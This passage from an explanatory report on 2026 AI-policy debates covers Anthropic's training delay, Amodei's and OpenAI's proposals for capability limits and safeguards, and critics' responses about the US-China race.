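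These decisions are weaker evidence about a long slowdown. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Part of the work also serves the goal of staying ahead of China, since better security makes it harder for a foreign government or competitor to steal the weights. Anthropic's decision shows that a leading company will accept a small setback for safety when a rival is close, but not what the company would do if it stood to lose its lead.

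### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei also outlined a law in his November essay. It would let a government agency block a training run if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards, a power that Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, considers the most far-reaching part. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do.

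He still combines this with pressure on China. In a footnote to the essay he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, so he supports practical cooperation. But he also backs three proposals in Congress to tighten the chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, he answers the objection that China won't wait by saying that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This reverses the usual race argument by treating the lead over China as a reason to be careful.

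Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal later the same day. They asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they look at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses", and acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would be left behind. This applies the race argument to companies, and it would hold even if all of them were American.

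OpenAI had been more openly national in September. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has a section headed "The United States should lead". Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* that the company published it while the American and Chinese governments were holding talks. An American-led international standard could include Chinese companies, but they might have reason to see it as a way of protecting the American position.

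OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In the race model, if companies publish comparable scores without agreeing on limits, each one learns more exactly how close its rivals are, and the leader may cut precautions to stay ahead. If they do agree on limits, the scores could help them check that nobody is cheating. According to Constantin, OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

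### The critics' replies

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since the principle of showing safeguards first would restrict a company that followed it. But without a numerical limit or an enforcer, nobody can tell when a company has gone too far.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas for legislation had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had replied to the September calls by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to their requests for a government approval process and for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel".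 Sacks thought that market pressure and liability for harmful products were enough to discipline companies. If he is right, the companies don't need Chinese participation or a new law to slow down. But liability mostly applies after harm has happened, and an American court would find it hard to hold a Chinese developer responsible.

Bauschard asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders might respond by spending more and sharing less, which would reduce the time the advantage was supposed to provide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

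The AI Futures Project disagreed with Amodei about how much time the American lead provides. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thought an agreement with China was probably necessary. He wanted American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that they were serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international deal. If that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he wanted the companies to resume as slowly as they could "without losing to China". Lifland therefore also accepts a version of the race argument, but only if negotiation fails.
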